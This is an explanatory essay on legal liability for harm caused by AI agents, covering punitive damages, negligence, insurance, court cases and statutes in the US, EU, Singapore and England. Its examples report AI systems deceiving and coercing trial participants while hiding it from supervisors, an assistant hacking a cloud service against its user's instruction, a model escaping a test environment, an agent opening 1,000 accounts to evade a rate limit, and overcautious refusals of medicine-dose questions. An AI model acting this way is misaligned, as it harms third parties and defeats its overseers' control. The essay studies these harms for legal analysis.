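Some catastrophes would cost more than any developer could pay. Weil's solution is to charge developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it, through punitive damages (damages above the victim's loss). In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

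0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

A $2 billion award makes the developer face the whole risk only if a near miss is certain. If the developer expects a near miss in only a tenth of such deployments, the award adds just $200 million to its expected costs, and the court would have to award $20 billion instead. As near misses become rarer, the necessary award eventually exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose the developer can pay at most $100 billion, and a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening and would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion. Even if every near miss led to a $100 billion award, near misses would need about a 1% chance, ten times that of the catastrophe, for the developer to face the full risk (0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion).

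Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if catastrophes give few such warnings, or if the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents do little to prevent large ones, though he sees no strong reason to expect either. He also acknowledges legal obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but state courts or legislatures could change that requirement. The size of the awards is a harder problem because the Constitution limits it, and states cannot override that limit. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and the award in the clinical trial example is 200 times the compensatory damages.

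### Insolvency and insurance

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives developers worse incentives than negligence when a catastrophe would bankrupt them. Like the start-up in the coding example, they cannot lose more than they own. But under negligence, they can avoid liability altogether by taking extra care.

He illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, risks causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows the sum of each regime's cost and the developer's expected loss from liability. The last column assumes that a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care.

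| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $200m |

A developer that cares only about money chooses the basic regime under strict liability. Under negligence it chooses the advanced one, but only if the court accepts that regime as reasonable care. By Learned Hand's formula the court should not accept it, because the comprehensive regime costs another $150 million and avoids an expected loss of $800 million (0.4% of $200 billion). If the court requires the comprehensive regime, the advanced one no longer protects the developer, and the basic one is again the cheapest. Negligence does better than strict liability only if courts require less than the formula does, or if juries give developers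 some credit for partial care.

Compulsory insurance would deal with the problem more directly. Weil proposes that legislatures require cover that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Suppose an insurer covers the full $200 billion and charges the expected loss. The premium is $2 billion under the basic regime and $200 million under the comprehensive one, so the comprehensive regime becomes the cheapest, at $400 million in total. A developer that could neither buy cover nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy its model. Insurers would in effect decide which models the public gets, and Weil admits that this is partly regulation. There may be no insurer able to pay for the largest risks. In the earlier *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil also suggests putting part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

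### Ramakrishnan's case against strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm its model causes but receives only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet. Suppose such teaching is worth $100 million a year to society and enables $20 million of theft, and the developer collects $10 million of the benefit. If the developer had to pay for the theft, it would lose $10 million a year and withdraw the feature, although society is $80 million better off with it. For the same reason, a developer might make its model refuse to discuss safe doses of a common medicine because a few users might misuse the answer.

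Weil would pay for such benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not affect how a model answers a particular question, because the developer would keep the subsidy and still avoid liability by having the model refuse. He argues that only a subsidy for specific capabilities would help, and he doubts that any legislature will enact one.

This objection is strong against strict liability for everything a model enables, but weak against H 8052, which excludes deliberate misuse and requires wrongful conduct by the AI system. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability for egregious malfunctions would largely avoid the problem, since a model that behaves so badly probably results from negligence anyway. He is more critical of strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" capabilities. An ability to attack power grids would presumably qualify,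 but it is less clear whether an ability to find flaws in sophisticated code would, since defenders need it too. He thinks courts could draw the line only by weighing risks against benefits, as they already do in negligence cases. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would choose among negligence, products liability, strict liability and new legislation according to the setting.

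Ramakrishnan also finds gaps in products liability and vicarious liability. Products liability applies to products that are sold or commercially distributed, so it would not cover a developer that lets someone steal its weights or that uses a dangerous model internally. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. Products liability would not apply because OpenAI had not sold that model. Juries in products liability cases also focus on a product's design, when the real failure may be poor testing or monitoring. Vicarious liability would not reach the developer of a model that someone else has downloaded, because the model no longer acts on the developer's behalf. Nor would it reach a testing firm that carelessly declared a model safe.

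### Two ways to extend negligence

Ramakrishnan would make it easier to prove that a developer was careless. Under his malfunction doctrine, a victim who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without expert evidence or other proof of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. Signs of a malfunction include conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, a breach of clear safety expectations, and behaviour contrary to the developer's intentions.

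Ramakrishnan would also widen the duty of care, because making carelessness easier to prove doesn't help a victim if the developer owes them no duty. If a stock trader's parrot escapes and a stranger loses money by acting on what it says, the trader owes the stranger nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks the same rule currently protects a developer whose model commits fraud. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a human did them.

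One of Ramakrishnan's examples resembles the case of the overloaded service. A model repeatedly accesses a company's database without destroying anything, but the company has to spend heavily to investigate the access and protect itself. A human who did this might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could base a new duty on that statute. The owner of the overloaded service could argue that opening 1,000 accounts to evade a limit is similar, and use that argument to claim for the lost contract.

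Both proposals compare the AI agent with a human. Under H 8052, the developer is liable if the coding agent did what would be a tort for a human and nobody downstream was at fault, however well the developer tested the agent. Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, the patient's case goes to a jury, which may still decide that the developer took reasonable care. If a careless developer's model behaves as well as a careful human would, H 8052 would protect the developer completely, but Ramakrishnan would let the victim sue because, in his view, the developer's conduct is what matters.

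### Should liability come first?

In their 2024 article for Lawfare, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece. Developers understand their models better than regulators do, and the prospect of paying for harm would keep them looking for new safety measures after they had met every official requirement. A jury also knows more than a regulator about the danger of a particular system, because it hears the case after the system has failed.

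They also disagreed about the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to insure themselves but caps their liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues saw it as a possible model for AI. Weil objected that a cap makes sense only where regulators know how to make the technology safe, which they do for reactors but not for highly capable AI.

Weil accepts that liability does little to solve international competition. In *The Limits of Liability*, Weil (2024) adds that it would hardly constrain a government that nationalised the leading labs, since governments are often immune from suit and officials respond more to political pressure than to costs.

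Ramakrishnan also argues that liability discourages developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. A test that reveals a danger can help victims prove causation. It also shows that the developer knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Strict liability would not remove the incentive to avoid such tests, because any evidence that a model causes harm would still cost the developer money. Weil's near-miss awards could strengthen that incentive, because the jury would need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and a developer that had measured it would have produced that estimate for the plaintiffs.

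Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer failed to look for harms, disclose them or hire independent evaluators, and could make directors personally liable after some catastrophes. He doubts this would be enough. In September 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he believed they were emerging, and that the law should require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision.

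## Deployers and users: how courts, statutes and official guidance divide responsibility

Weil and Ramakrishnan concentrate on developers, but there is also a case for making deployers pay. A deployer chooses the AI agent's task, what it may do without approval and how closely staff watch it. The deployer also knows which outside services the agent will use, while the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know this. The deployer has usually dealt with the person harmed, too. An airline's customer, for example, can find the airline but may not know whose model runs its chatbot.

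The case against holding deployers liable is that they usually cannot inspect or retrain the model, and may never see the developer's safety tests. Supply contracts can also leave them with the loss. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *AI liability: No regulation, no caselaw? No problem for English law says the UKJT*, describes a "squeezed middle" of firms that build on or deploy other companies' models. These firms may be liable to the people they deal with but unable to make their suppliers accept the same liability. An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, helps only if the supplier agrees to give one and can afford to honour it.

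Suppose the deployer in the coding example has to pay the patient $10 million, and its contract caps the intermediary's liability at $60,000, a year's fees. The deployer bears the other $9.94 million. The cap also leaves the intermediary with little reason to add its $50,000 check on second accounts, which would save it only

0.008 × $60,000 = $480 a year

Together, the deployers would save far more, $80,000 a year. But if 400 firms use the tool, each saves only $200, so no firm would pay for the check by itself or spend much time negotiating for it.

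### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven would hold developers ultimately accountable for most harm. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) uses economics to examine what each liability rule encourages people to do. A shorter essay for Lawfare, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), calls the developer the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The developer chooses the training data and safeguards, and can spread their cost over all its customers through the price.

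Herbosch makes an exception for users who understand the risk. If a doctor knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway, making only the developer pay gives the doctor no reason to be careful and might keep a useful but imperfect tool off the market. So a user's responsibility should increase with their ability to make an informed choice, and developers should warn users about their systems' limits. Warnings work less well for complex systems, where Herbosch would leave more of the responsibility with the developer.

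Negligence law gives developers too little reason to invest in safety if victims cannot prove their cases. If only a quarter of victims could prove theirs, a firm causing $80,000 a year in avoidable harm would expect to pay $20,000, so it would skip a $50,000 precaution. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice that lets patients recover for a lost chance of avoiding harm. If there was a 40% chance that better testing would have prevented an outage that caused $10 million in losses, the victim would recover nothing under the usual rule, because the outage would probably have happened anyway. The lost-chance rule would award the victim 40% of the loss, or $4 million.

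Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable for it. This is less convincing, because a manufacturing defect normally affects a single unit, while inadequate training data affects every copy of the model. A court would also have to decide how much data is adequate, and there is no general answer to that question.

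### Air Canada and Workday

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what its chatbot told customers. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, and the chatbot told him he could claim the bereavement discount after travelling. Another page on the site said he could not. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

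The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate; it did not impose strict liability. The airline had offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) suggests that a future defendant might do better by showing how it trained and tested its system, or by relying on a disclaimer. Sookman also cites a report that the chatbot did not use AI, which makes the case a weaker guide to systems that do. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, whereas the patient in the coding example has no such relationship with the deployer.

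In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected job applicants are suing the software vendor Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age, disability and sex. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's legal agents as well as the employer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco accepted that Workday could be such an agent, because employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that the ruling relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself. Because the alleged agent was Workday rather than its software, Lin did not have to decide whether a program can be a legal agent.

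In June 2026 Workday argued that its liability under California's discrimination statute should depend on its customers' liability. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Judge Lin disagreed. Under that statute, a legal agent is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination, so a vendor acting as an agent can't escape liability merely because its customer has a defence.

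No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated. The court has conditionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim for age discrimination, and the parties were still exchanging evidence in April (AI Law Wiki, *Mobley v Workday Inc*). In July, Lin refused Workday permission to appeal immediately on the age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Workday denies that its software discriminated, saying that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

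*Mobley* matters most where a statute puts duties on employers or similar bodies and their legal agents. The patient would gain little from it, because the coding tool's vendor is already liable in tort for its own carelessness.

### A barred excuse and a wider definition of a product

A California statute would now bar Air Canada's argument. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

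The statute does not bar other defences. A defendant can still offer evidence that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. It can also deny that it was careless, because AB 316 does not relieve the plaintiff of proving the claim. A permitted argument may differ little from the forbidden one. For example, a developer barred from arguing that it is not liable because the model did it can still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the model did.

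The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further by making manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Article 4 expressly counts software as a product, a question American courts have yet to settle. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable if the software makes the product defective.

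A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name or trademark. In the coding example, the intermediary is the tool's manufacturer. The model's developer is the manufacturer of a component, and is also liable if a defect in the model made the tool defective.

Under Article 8, a firm counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product safety rules define which modifications are substantial. If they set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. A firm that fine-tunes a customer-service model to attack computer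 networks and then sells it would very probably qualify, but one that only fine-tunes the model to follow its house style would not. The modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product it did not change, but that will be hard to show for a neural network, because fine-tuning can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

### Guidance from Singapore and England

Singapore and England have no comparable statutes. Official bodies in both have instead published documents, not binding on courts, that examine how far existing law covers harm caused by AI. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority convened more than 20 people, including lawyers, academics and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and reported their discussions in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published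 *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of English law by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in July 2026.

The Singapore paper lists seven kinds of party: model developers, deployers, end users, third parties and three kinds of intermediary. Among the intermediaries, tooling providers supply the tools an AI agent uses, platform providers supply the software for building agents, and system providers build the finished agent.

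The paper applies this map to a case much like the overloaded service. Alice tells her AI assistant to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud service that holds her details is down for maintenance, and the assistant hacks into it. The hack prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' data, which thieves then use. Alice had told the assistant to ask before doing anything drastic, but its written reasoning shows it decided not to wait because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

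The supplier's terms of use made Alice responsible for the assistant's actions. Those terms cannot bind the cloud service or its other customers, who never agreed to them, so these victims would have to sue in negligence. The group asked what each party could control. The model developer could train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and the supplier could test the finished assistant and add approval steps. The paper suggests judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user" and questions whether she should have to watch an assistant meant to save her the trouble. The hack may have happened even though everyone took reasonable care.

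The group disagreed about foreseeability. Courts in Singapore generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. On that view, a firm that deploys a trading agent should foresee financial loss, even if it never imagined that the agent would steal, and the makers of the coding tool could foresee an outage without foreseeing 1,000 accounts. Some members went further and argued that anyone who deploys an AI agent accepts the risk of surprising behaviour, since agents are known for it. But if "something unexpected" counts as a foreseeable harm, foreseeability hardly limits liability.

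The English statement is more definite. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it says a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. Whittaker, a member of the expert group, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. The statement puts more of the risk on intermediaries and deployers than Herbosch would.

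An organisation may also owe a duty that it cannot pass to a supplier. A hospital trust that uses an outside company's diagnostic tool could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if the trust took every reasonable step. It would then have to seek a contribution from the company. If the injured person was careless, for instance by ignoring the system's warnings, a court can reduce the damages but not eliminate them.

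The two documents agree on most of the basics. Liability has to fall on people and firms, not on AI systems. Parties within the value chain will divide it mostly by contract, and negligence will cover most claims by outsiders. Both documents say that the common law can probably cope with many cases, but that proving what caused an AI system's behaviour is likely to be difficult. English courts could respond by drawing inferences against a defendant that kept poor records, or by asking whether its carelessness materially contributed to the harm. Singapore's group suggested record-keeping requirements and presumptions in favour of victims.

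The English and Singapore guidance is least certain about harm that no one could foresee. The English statement accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops further. The Singapore group considered strict liability, perhaps with one party paying the victim first and then recovering the money from the others, but could not agree on whether it suits AI agents. Strict product liability does not currently fill the gap, because Singapore's rules do not cover losses from AI and England's generally apply only when AI is part of a physical product.

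The owner of the overloaded service has a better chance of recovering for the lost contract in Singapore than in England. English courts, like American ones, rarely allow a negligence claim for purely economic loss, whereas Singapore's highest court decided in *Spandeck* (2007) to apply one duty-of-care test to every type of loss. In Singapore the owner must still show a close enough relationship with the defendant, and some of the working group doubted that even the hacked cloud service could do so.

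### When several suppliers' agents cause harm together

Suppose the coding tool now divides its task between two AI agents from other companies. One opens 1,000 accounts, treating them as test accounts. The other sends requests from all of them, keeping each account within the limit of 100 a minute. Together the accounts send 100,000 requests a minute, and the service goes down. No human chose this combination, and neither agent had the information to detect the danger.

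Srinivasan, writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog in 2026, argues that current law is not ready for such cases. The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance, but here the coordinating agent selected them while running. The deployer may not even know which agents took part. Srinivasan adds that AB 316 does not specify which of the companies loses the autonomy defence. The wording suggests that all of them do, since each developed or used AI, but it does not settle which of them has to pay.

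Srinivasan proposes a record of every handoff between AI agents, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. In the example, the record would show whether the coordinating agent had told the others about the rate limit. Besides storing the records, someone would have to protect them and decide who may read them, because instructions may contain trade secrets or medical data. The records also wouldn't necessarily show why the agents acted.

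A second proposal would give each agent a verifiable identity, so that a victim could trace the agent to its developer. Someone would have to issue and check these identities. Services that refused unidentified agents would shut out some hobbyists and small firms, while services that accepted them would let in agents that victims might be unable to trace. Even a perfect identity system would show only who built an agent, not whether the developer was careless.

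Finally, Srinivasan wants legislatures to specify how liability divides and offers three options. If one company went bankrupt, the others would cover its share under joint and several liability. Under liability in proportion to fault, the victim would bear that loss and would also have to prove each company's part in the harm. The third option presumes that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. That developer would sometimes pay for faults in agents it had never heard of, and might respond by working only with large suppliers that can offer indemnities. But this option has an advantage over the other two, because the developer would need good records to rebut the presumption and is well placed to keep them.

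### The coding agent in California and Europe

If California law applies to the original example with one coding tool, AB 316 bars all four parties from blaming the tool's autonomy. The patient still has to prove that at least one of them was careless and that this caused the injury, and the parties can still argue that a missed drug warning was unforeseeable. The owner of the service probably recovers nothing, because AB 316 doesn't change the rule on purely economic loss.

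If the patient wins, the jury has to divide the fault without guidance from AB 316. In California negligence cases, each defendant is liable for all the economic damages, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only for its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Suppose $6 million of the patient's $10 million is for economic damages and $4 million is for pain and suffering, and the intermediary is bankrupt. The table shows what the patient can collect under two possible verdicts.

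| | Intermediary 50%, developer 30%, deployer 20% | Intermediary 20%, developer 60%, deployer 20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Economic damages | $6.0m | $6.0m |
| Pain and suffering, from the developer | $1.2m | $2.4m |
| Pain and suffering, from the deployer | $0.8m | $0.8m |
| Total | $8.0m | $9.2m |

In the EU, if the tool went on the market after 9 December 2026, the patient would have to prove that it was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use, and opening 1,000 accounts to get round a limit may well count as one. The nurse's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. In most member states, the manufacturer has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge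 available at the time.

The owner of the service cannot recover anything under the directive, because only natural persons can claim under it and it does not cover lost business. Unless the deployer or the user substantially modified the tool, they are not manufacturers, so the patient could sue them only under national law, which usually requires fault.

That leaves the intermediary and the developer. If the model was defective, each is liable for the full amount, and national law and their contract determine how they share it. But if the defect came only from the permissions the intermediary gave the tool, the developer is not liable under the directive. The patient then has a strict liability claim for the whole loss against the intermediary, a start-up with $1 million.
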